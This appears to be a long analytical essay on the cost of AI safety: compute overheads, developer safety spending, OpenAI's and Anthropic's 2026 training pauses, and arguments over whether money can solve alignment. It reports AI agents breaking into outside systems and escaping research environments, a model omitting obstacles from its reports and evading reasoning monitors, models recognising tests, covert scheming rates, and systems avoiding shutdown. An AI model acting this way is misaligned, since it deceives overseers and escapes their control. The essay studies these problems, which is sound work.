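A developer can also give up revenue for safety by not selling part of what it has built. In September 2026, the Axios article *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Anthropic has released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards.

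Restricting a model's use leaves its underlying abilities unchanged, so tests of the unrestricted model do not measure the resulting losses. Ordinary customers can be refused help that would have been harmless in their case, as when a security engineer wants to test their own company's defences. The developer loses sales, especially if a rival offers the missing function.

A developer that restricts a model's release can still use the full model, including for its own research, so it may lose revenue without losing its technical lead. That makes restricted release easier to accept than a safeguard that weakens the model. But it mainly protects against misuse by customers and would do little about a system pursuing its own goals inside the company.

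### Concentrating the cost on dangerous tasks

Anthropic's two-stage filter adds little compute because it runs the more demanding check only on a few suspicious exchanges. It is a small-scale example of Ozzie Gooen's proposal in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*. If a fraction p of a system's actions uses m times the usual compute, total compute rises by p(m − 1). For example, if a developer uses 20 times the usual compute on 1% of actions, the total rises by 0.01 × 19, or 19%, whereas treating every action this way would add 1,900%.

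The extra money could pay for more checking when the system acts, or for a separate model that developers have vetted more thoroughly. Gooen thinks some critical tasks are fairly obvious, such as developing advanced AI models and migrating a major corporate database. He also expects customers would choose a more reliable system for some of their most important work even if it cost 100 times as much.

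Companies already confine some risks to a small part of their work, for instance by letting only a few trusted employees use the bank account and having everyone else submit requests. Gooen suggests that certain decisions in AI development could similarly be reserved for expensive, vetted AI agents, perhaps with government approval. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about an answer it has already given makes its behaviour easier to monitor. Developers need to spend this extra computing only when they want a closer look.

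If a developer is unsure which actions are dangerous and treats 10% as dangerous instead of 1%, the extra cost in the example rises from 19% to 190%. Overlooking dangerous actions is worse, because if a tenth of the total risk comes from actions that looked routine, that tenth remains however much the developer spends on the others. Gooen accepts that risk could be spread across too many actions for his proposal to work, but does not expect this if developers make a decent effort.

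Anthropic's filters only weakly support his optimism, because people can describe in advance most of the weapons information they want to block. It is harder to say in advance which steps of a long research or software project could contribute to a catastrophe, because each may be harmless on its own. An AI system working against its developers would also have reason to do so through tasks they considered routine.

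### Whether alignment pays for itself

Some alignment work makes a product better, so a developer would want to do it anyway. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The two main stages of training for the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. That excludes the experiments and the cost of human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment at the time than training larger ones.

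Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious version of this argument about AGI in 2023. Like Leike, he expects today's methods to fail once a model's work is too complicated for people to check. He thinks a company could not sell such a model throughout the economy without being able to make sure it obeyed the law. He also thinks society would not let anyone deploy a system that people widely believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

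He expects a public reaction as intense as the one to covid, and perhaps as badly organised, and thinks an alignment method would have to win broad agreement that it worked. The ability to align an AGI could then be the bottleneck to using it, and a company or country that wanted to win the race would have to invest heavily in alignment. He argues that alignment would be extremely valuable commercially even if this happened in only half of the possible futures.

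If he is right, much of the conflict between safety and competitiveness disappears, because nobody can use an unaligned system as a product. But customers reward reliability they can see. They soon notice when a model ignores instructions or invents facts, and can switch to another. Suppose one system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Both would probably work well every day until the catastrophe, and most of the victims would be people who had never bought either. A customer therefore has little reason to pay more for the safer one.

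InstructGPT shows that a model can gain one kind of safety without the other. People preferred it to GPT-3, but it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and in this respect it was more dangerous. When Ouyang and colleagues told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, mostly protect people other than the customer, who sees only a small extra cost and an occasional refusal. A company may still pay for such protection because of its principles, its reputation or the law.

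Aschenbrenner's argument relies mainly on pressure from the public and governments. To work, that pressure would have to come early enough, and people would have to be able to tell an aligned system from one that only appears aligned. Rules about which systems a company may sell would not cover the ones it builds and uses internally. Limits on development would be harder to agree on and enforce.

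### The price of unknown measures

These figures are for existing measures, most of which filter a model's conversations, help people read its reasoning or teach it to refuse requests. Aligning an AGI may require methods that nobody has found yet, so nobody can measure their effects on performance and computing. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that work on current models does not directly address problems that appear only in superhuman systems. Askell and colleagues warned that the small effects of their prompt did not rule out larger effects from stronger measures.

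The percentages also leave out the cost of research, which for AGI could be by far the larger part of the bill.

Companies are also more likely to deploy safeguards with low overhead. Anthropic's first prototype had too much overhead to be practical, and Ouyang and colleagues expected that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. The figures for measures in use are therefore low partly because of this selection. Some of the academic figures are probably too high, because the researchers added a few minutes of simple safety training to a finished model, whereas a large developer can take more care to preserve the model's abilities. We can't tell from either kind of figure how much safety work an AGI would need. A developer whose filters have an overhead of 1% today could later face any of the requirements in the earlier example, from 8 of its 100 units to more than it has.

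## What developers have spent and given up for safety

In the earlier example, a developer acting alone could spend 10 of its 100 units on safety. No audited figure appears to exist for what any real developer spends. The best substitute is Anthropic's measurement of its own computing use during one week in July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, about 6% of the computing used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12%.

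The true share could be higher, because Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers computing an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on people than on machines. The share could also be lower in other weeks, or if an outsider decided what counts as safety. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it writes that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. The 6% is therefore what one company devotes to safety under competition, and may be well below what it would devote under an agreement.

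### Spending in dollars

The accounts Anthropic filed in October 2026 to go public give a rough idea of what this share costs. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. If 6% of that $5.93 billion was for safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on safety computing in six months, or roughly 2% of its revenue. This estimate leaves out salaries and assumes that the week in July was typical.

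Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and their chips, according to a Financial Times count compiled after the companies' first-quarter results. Anthropic's safety computing, at about $720 million a year, would be about a thousandth of that. One company's running costs are not directly comparable with other companies' investments, but even ten developers spending as much as Anthropic on safety computing would together spend only about 1% of what the four companies planned to invest.

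Some of the better-known sums from outside the companies are smaller still. The British government started the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and in 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research. Both figures are old, and adding them to Anthropic's would not give a total for the field, because each organisation defines safety work differently.

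Staff numbers are no clearer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, gives a total of about 5,300 Anthropic employees at the end of September 2026, but this total does not show how many work on safety. Greenblatt's figure of about ten people per company is a guess and counts only people trying to implement measures against an AI takeover.

Lack of money does not explain why the share is so low. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, although it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing over the coming years. It is short of computing power, and told investors that its customers want more than it has. When it uses a chip for safety research, it cannot use that chip to serve customers or train a stronger model.

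### A third of the research budget

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, although the two figures are not fully comparable, since Bengio's covers whole budgets and a wider range of work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) provides a way to estimate what a developer would lose by spending that much.

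In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing it uses, so halving that computing slows the research by about 29%. In Gan's main scenario, going from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts takes 18 months at full speed.

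If a developer raised safety from 6% to a third of its research computing, the share left for capability research would fall from 94% to 67%. By Gan's formula, capability research would slow by about 16%. Because the developer's total computing keeps growing, the 18 months would become about 20. A developer acting alone would need a lead of more than two months to do this without being overtaken.

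A developer can also take the extra computing from what it uses to serve customers. This keeps capability research on schedule but reduces sales. Gan compares the two sources by how much customers lose, including from waiting longer for better models. If a developer already uses more than about 64% of its computing for research, customers lose less when it slows research, because taking a little computing from a large research effort hardly delays it. Anthropic spends at least 73% of its computing bill on something other than paying customers. On these figures, its customers would lose least if it increased safety work by slowing its own capability research.

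Gan also calculates how much the extra safety research reduces risk, assuming that customers give up services worth about two months of the 18 and that the developer does more of the safety work early, when it protects against more of the later danger. A 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%. Gan bases these numbers on assumed risks and does not offer them as forecasts. But on those assumptions, a sacrifice larger than any developer has yet made still leaves a risk that few people would call acceptable.

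### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. It set up a team for this, called Superalignment, but disbanded it in May 2024 after the team's leaders resigned. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its total computing never came close to 20%. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the amount at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

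OpenAI has since described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, not to that team in particular. If so, the team's share does not show how much of the pledge the company kept. The wording was also vague, and one of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each.

Even on the generous reading, the pledge would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing over time, because it covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing grows tenfold, a fifth of the old amount is 2% of the new one. A pledge of a share of current spending, like Bengio's one-third, would not shrink this way.

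### How much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, so spending a similar amount to reduce it could be worthwhile.

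Jones's second argument uses the value that American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over two decades, this comes to about $5,000 per person a year, and Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP annually could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, a fuller model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if it gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

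One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion, hundreds of times Anthropic's estimated spending on safety computing. Five per cent is about $1.5 trillion, twice what the four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Not all of it would go to alignment, because Jones is also concerned about people using AI to kill on a huge scale, for instance with an engineered virus, as Gilson (2026) explains in an article for Stanford's business school. Jones told Gilson he could not give an exact figure for the right amount.

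Jones's estimate of how much society should spend on safety varies a lot with his assumptions. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting reports that it is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is half as large as in his main case, 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their descendants.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even higher figure with a different model. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the bad outcomes, even if their probability is only 1%, in line with Yann LeCun's low estimates. The model assumes that nobody can halt AI development and that the payment removes the risk completely. The paper concludes that underinvestment in safety is "colossal".

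That conclusion also assumes that the extra money would work. Jones makes the effectiveness of spending an input to his model, and the sufficiency and insufficiency views disagree about exactly that input. If the missing research needs time or a new idea more than money, his method gives a smaller safety budget, even though the danger is just as great. His figures are therefore better evidence of how much loss society should accept to avoid a catastrophe than of how large a research budget it needs. Society could also accept that loss in the form of slower development.

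### The delays of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some time as well as money after each discovered that AI agents it was testing had got into the computer systems of outside organisations.

| What stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | OpenAI gave no total |
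| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Summer | Several weeks |
| Training, and most internal use, of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Permanently; OpenAI released a successor on 17 November |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, often on long tasks in which it writes and runs programs. OpenAI announced its pause on August 18. One reason it gave was the July incident, in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that capabilities had begun to advance much faster and that the company had committed to stepping in when they outpaced its safety work,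 according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

OpenAI used the two weeks to secure its research environments and test them against attack. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, meeting the new standards had caused "significant costs and delays" to its research. Some of the costs are permanent. OpenAI now has automated systems monitor its most capable models whenever they use tools, and it estimates that this adds 20% to the computing needed to run them. Anthropic's filter for customers' conversations adds about 1%, but OpenAI's system has to follow an agent's actions over a whole task.

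Anthropic announced its own measures on 31 August. It paused the riskier training environments, halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability, and moved about 150 engineers, just under 3% of its staff, to the effort. It later told investors that it had also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

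The September pause at OpenAI followed a smaller incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up. OpenAI fixed these problems, cut the models off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

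No one outside OpenAI had confirmed that it was ready to resume frontier training. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

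### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a product over alignment. In late September, OpenAI said it would not release the model because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, a nearly equal model, so customers lost less than they might have.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months after that announcement, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned the scrapped release for October, so its customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra.

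The wait may not have solved the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is close to one of the faults OpenAI had given as reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the similar scores less reassuring, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI does not compare the new model with GPT-6.1, which it replaced, so it may still be an improvement on that model.

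### How much the developers gave up

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work voluntarily. OpenAI interrupted work on its most advanced models twice in about two months, and held back GPT-6.1 when, in Mowshowitz's opinion, Anthropic clearly had the best model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers will give up nothing for safety unless a law forces them to.

The amounts were small, however. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and the first covered only one kind of training. Neither company stopped selling its existing models. There is no published figure for the revenue they lost, but OpenAI seems to have suffered little lasting harm to its competitive position. When it released GPT-6.2, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful one on a test of professional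 work.

Self-interest also explains some of the delays. A company whose agents break into other people's systems faces angry customers, investigations and possibly lawsuits, so it has good reason to fix the problem even if it doesn't care about long-term risks.

More importantly, most of the work during the pauses was on problems that engineers knew how to solve, and OpenAI could expect from the beginning to finish in weeks. Developers have yet to show what they would do if their most capable model were unsafe and nobody knew how to fix it or how many years that would take. GPT-6.1 is the closest case, because no software update makes a model stay within its instructions. OpenAI replaced it within two months with a model that may share some of its faults.

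### Anthropic's pledge to pause

For that harder case, Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs at each level of capability. The third version of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. The news site Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

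A company with a large lead can pause and still be ahead when it resumes. The new policy therefore keeps the commitment to pause when pausing would set Anthropic back least, and removes it in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut safety. Anthropic can reply that stopping alone in a close race would make nobody safer. Anthropic now promises to give up no more than roughly its lead if it acts alone.

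The policy sets a minimum, which Anthropic exceeded in the summer when it paused some training in a close race. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic, counted the dropped pledge among the company's failures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing decisions in which the company had given something up, including delaying its model Mythos, filtering very strictly against biological weapons and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a substantial amount, but thinks that other considerations forced its decision in several cases.

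Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. The company also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up AI development.

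## Why spending might not be enough

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could resume work within weeks because their engineers knew how to close most of the holes they had found. The insufficiency view is that some problems have no such fix at any budget a developer or state would accept. The five main arguments for this view lead to different conclusions about spending, partly because people who say alignment cannot be solved may mean different things.

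Some people who doubt that spending would be enough may mean that alignment is unsolvable, so that no method would make an AGI both safe and competitive however long people looked for one. Few people hold this view. Even Yudkowsky thinks that alignment would take only months with a textbook from the future. A more common claim is that somebody will build AGI before researchers solve alignment. It may also be possible to solve alignment but not to verify the solution. A developer might then build a safe system, perhaps partly by luck, and be unable to tell it from a dangerous one.

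If alignment is unsolvable, research can at best prove this and so persuade people to stop. If time is short, money speeds up work that researchers can do in parallel, but work that must be done in sequence requires delaying AGI. If nobody can verify the result, a bigger budget may produce a safe system, but the people deciding whether to release it must still estimate the chance of catastrophe, and weak evidence cannot justify an estimate low enough to meet a strict limit.

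### Tests that end before the danger begins

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a Cold Takes essay by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, compares AI safety with car safety. Crash tests give carmakers a fairly good idea of what will happen on the road. If carmakers miss a fault, the worst outcome tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why people may learn much less from testing an AI system.

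A system that behaves better after a change in its training may have become more honest or just better at hiding its dishonesty. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France while concealing his drug use. The King Lear problem is that a system may behave well while people can switch it off but differently once they can't, like the daughters who flattered Lear until he gave them his kingdom. Existing systems may also lack the abilities that researchers most need to study, much as lab mice are a limited guide to human medicine. Nobody knows what systems far more capable than humans would be like, so methods that work on human-level systems could fail on them without anyone noticing.

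Spending more on testing helps only if a deceptive system sometimes fails a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. An honest system passes every test, and a deceptive one passes each test with probability s, independently of the others. After n passes, the chance that the system is honest is 1/(1 + sⁿ). If s is 0.9, 20 passes raise this chance from 50% to 89%. If s is 0.999, 20 passes raise it to only 50.5%, and 1,000 passes raise it to only 73%. If a deceptive system never fails, the chance stays at 50% however many tests the developer pays for.

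Yudkowsky and Soares think the conditions under which AI is tested matter more than the number of tests. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the website for their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. Researchers can only test safely in the first period, but alignment has to hold in the second. They compare this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out how he would rule a country. He may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and remove him.

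Developers could trick a weak AI into believing that it could seize power, but this would test only systems that people can fool. They could also examine a system's internal workings. But to apply what they learned to a much more capable successor, they would need a theory of how those workings change as systems grow more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory on a system that could actually seize power.

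Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares building an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching a space probe, which no technician can reach to repair. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to receive software updates from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA lost contact for good. NASA also lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had built up in its feed lines over 11 months in space. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth could have reproduced those 11 months exactly.

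But other probes have worked, so an irreversible project can succeed if its builders know enough. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and credit such successes to strong theories, which they think AI researchers lack. Their argument therefore holds only if research doesn't produce a good enough theory before somebody builds a superintelligence.

Their critics think researchers can learn a lot before the decisive attempt. Christiano expects ordinary trial and error to give plenty of feedback about what works. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, has pointed out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well. Carlsmith adds that developers might catch a system attempting a takeover and learn from its failure. The break-in at Hugging Face was a much smaller failure, but people survived it, studied it and changed their safeguards.

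Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay concluded that both sides accept the value of such lessons but disagree about how many will still apply to a superintelligence. Historical analogies can't settle that disagreement. Yudkowsky uses the example of France, which had one chance to stop the German invasion of 1940 and failed. One reader replied that the German attack was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. Another thought the answer depends on what a failed attempt at alignment would produce, since people could recover from a system that merely cheats or blunders but might not recover from one that schemes to seize power.

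A third reader commented on Chernobyl, which Yudkowsky mentions as a design that almost worked. According to this reader, at least two people had calculated in classified reports how the reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did, but the authorities thought the fix was too expensive for such a risk. If so, the disaster was a case of underinvestment, which is the kind of failure to worry about on the sufficiency view.

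### DeepMind's reliance on gradual progress

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* summarises the reasoning of people who experiment even though they can't test a superintelligence. Real systems behave in surprising ways, so they think the most efficient way to learn is to study the strongest AI available, even if what they learn is incomplete.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind would turn this into a programme. They consider systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and plan two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. People may not be able to judge such a system's work unaided, so two copies of it could help a human judge by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. Developers would use these judgements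 in training and search for situations in which the model might still behave badly. The second is for the case where training fails. Developers would treat the model like an employee they do not trust, limiting its access and recording its actions. A monitor that uses little compute would pass suspicious cases to a more capable one.

The programme rests on five assumptions about AI:

- Developers will keep using broadly the current methods.
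- AI capabilities will not stop at the human level.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI may speed up its own development.
- General capabilities will grow without large jumps, relative to the computing, data and research effort that go into them.

The best answer to the argument about testing is the assumption of gradual growth. If it holds, developers can test their methods on each new model and correct mistakes before they build a slightly stronger one. They then need safeguards only for the next few steps, not for a system of unlimited ability. Shah and colleagues can accept some surprises, provided they are rare, affect only narrow abilities and do not take a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step.

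The argument for gradual growth in AI abilities rests partly on the history of technology, in which large jumps are rare once many people are working to improve something. It also rests on forecasts of AI test scores. One study forecast scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another used models with a twentieth of the computing to predict a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point. An error of 20 points is large if a model could gain a dangerous ability within that range, but a developer can widen its safety margins to allow for this.

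The assumption does not limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could grow so quickly that several generations of models appear in the time developers now need to test one. Shah and colleagues expect AI would then have to do most of the safety work as well.

Even the size of the steps is disputed. In an online debate, an Anthropic researcher argued that AI progress is smooth but exponential, so each new model exceeds the last by a larger amount. A critic replied that this depends on the unit. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but its logarithm has grown linearly, and so have scores on a broad index of capabilities. For safety, the relevant unit is the one that best reflects how hard it is for one model to supervise the next, but neither debater measured that difficulty.

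In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant argued that even if capability grows smoothly, methods developed while people can survive failures and learn from them must still work once a failure would be fatal. DeepMind's approach partly addresses this difficulty, because the last system people can safely test should closely resemble the first one they can't. But two systems with nearly the same abilities may behave very differently if only one of them has a real chance to seize power and knows it.

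Shah and colleagues are cautious about how much they could prove. A developer could argue that the models of 2025 were too weak to cause severe harm, but Shah and colleagues expected this argument to stop working soon. A developer could then argue that its monitors would catch dangerous actions, or that its training gave the model the right goals. The strongest argument would require understanding a model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, which they consider far off. They also leave new risks from superintelligence to later work. Their programme therefore supports the sufficiency view mainly for the next few generations of AI.

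### Goals that training leaves open

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argued in 2024 that current training methods are too imprecise for systems that do long, original scientific work, such as projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. Nobody can list the obstacles of such a project in advance, so developers have to specify the outcome and let the system work out how to reach it. The system must therefore choose actions by the results it expects from them. It also has to learn new facts and skills as it works, which will take it into situations unlike those in its training.

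Developers train a system by rewarding or correcting what it does, but many goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that wants to help people and one that wants their approval will act alike as long as helping wins approval. Restraints may be just as unreliable. Gillen and Barnett compare some of them to the instinct to breathe in, which a person can resist while holding their breath. A more capable system might similarly find ways round a restraint that conflicts with its goals.

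According to this argument, more training of the same kind has limited benefit, because extra examples rule out some unintended goals but leave others that would show up only in situations no example covers. Gillen and Barnett think developers are unlikely to get an aligned system with current methods, though they do not claim that one is impossible. They also expect that keeping a misaligned system under control while it does useful research would be very difficult.

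One critic compared scientific research to chess. A chess program chooses strong moves without trying to prevent anyone from switching it off, and an AI might likewise produce good science without caring about its effects on the world. The reply was that a system capable of original science is extremely hard to keep within such a narrow domain. Another critic thought that a system's goals need not be fixed early in training. They could refer to concepts, such as what its users want, that the system understands better as it learns and receives feedback.

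Christiano replies with an analogy to animal breeding. He thinks that if humans were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely have these traits throughout the present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and smartest of them carefully ran the breeding, it might keep working until abilities were far beyond those of current humans. This would make Gillen and Barnett's argument more worrying for a superintelligence than for an AGI about as capable as skilled people.

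The Anthropic researcher in the debate about exponential progress agreed that current models are well aligned. But he worried that developers will increasingly train systems on long tasks where gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help them succeed. Such training would favour systems that do these things, regardless of what they had learned from human writing. He gave each of his scenarios a less than 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, so he regards the problem as serious but quite possibly solvable.

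### An attempt to train scheming away

Researchers can partly measure whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. A model is scheming if it pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. Since nobody can observe this directly, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the shortage of suitable systems to study has eased since Karnofsky wrote.

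OpenAI then trained versions of its models o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules prohibited covert action and strategic deception, and required the models to report violations and to refuse any task they could not do within the rules. OpenAI hoped the models would learn to follow these principles, instead of merely avoiding covert actions when they might be caught.

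To test whether the training carried over, other researchers independently built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total, using different methods and for different uses. OpenAI also separately checked conversations that resembled ordinary use, in which a model might, for example, falsely claim to have fixed a user's code.

| What the researchers measured | Before training | After training |
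|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, in situations quite unlike those in training. This weakens Gillen and Barnett's argument somewhat, because it suggests that training on behaviour can teach a model something beyond its examples. But none of these tasks resembled years of original research, and some serious failures remained. At a rate of 0.4%, a million similar tasks would still include about 4,000 with covert actions, although the rate in ordinary use could be lower because the tests were designed to provoke such actions.

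Deception in the realistic conversations fell by only a little more than half. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods, and does not fully understand the difference. One possible explanation is that the models recognised many of the other tests. To check this, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them rarer.

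The training also made the models more likely to recognise tests, so some of the thirtyfold improvement may not carry over to real use. This supports Karnofsky's argument about testing. In the earlier calculation, training may have made deception less likely but also raised s, the chance that a deceptive system passes. Ordinary training for capability also made the models more likely to recognise tests, so the problem may grow even if nobody tries to hide a model's faults.

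The signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests also suggest that spending might not be enough, though OpenAI could still detect them. OpenAI's researchers had relied on readable reasoning in the 2025 experiment, and warned that the field was not prepared for models that recognise tests and have reasoning nobody can read.

Extra effort has clearer results where a failure is visible. When OpenAI's agents escaped its research environments in September 2026, engineers could trace and close each escape route. Such work helps with DeepMind's second line of defence, which tries to contain a misaligned system, but engineers learn much less from it about what a system that stays inside would do if it had the chance to leave.

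OpenAI's account of the anti-scheming experiment doesn't give its cost, and the researchers did not compare different amounts of training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ten times the effort would reduce covert actions from 0.4% to 0.04% or mostly teach the models to hide them.

### Research that has to happen in order

Soares's imaginary 25-year project depends on the premise that some alignment research must happen in sequence. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* gives two of his examples from other fields, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Such work seems to require several years of uninterrupted thought by someone, and hiring a hundred more people does not shorten that time. If alignment needs a theory like that and AGI arrives before anyone develops it, alignment cannot be solved in time.

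Epoch AI gives a more general reason why research output does not grow in proportion to its budget. A manufacturer that doubles its staff and machines can make twice as many goods, but a second research team adds almost nothing if it writes the same paper as the first. The extra money helps only if the teams can do different useful work and combine the results.

A funder can respond by paying people to try different ideas. This works well if a few results are worth far more than the rest. Suppose the value of each attempt follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent α greater than 1, in which extreme values are fairly common. The expected value of the best of n attempts then grows roughly as n^(1/α). With α = 1.5, eight times as many attempts make the best result about four times as valuable on average. With a normal distribution, where extreme values are much rarer, the improvement would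 be far smaller. But if every attempt takes at least five years, funding more of them won't produce a result within two years.

AI systems that think faster than people might shorten even research steps that happen one after another. *Can we safely automate alignment research* recommends trying extremely hard to make such automation work, because people may have to do a great deal of safety research quickly.

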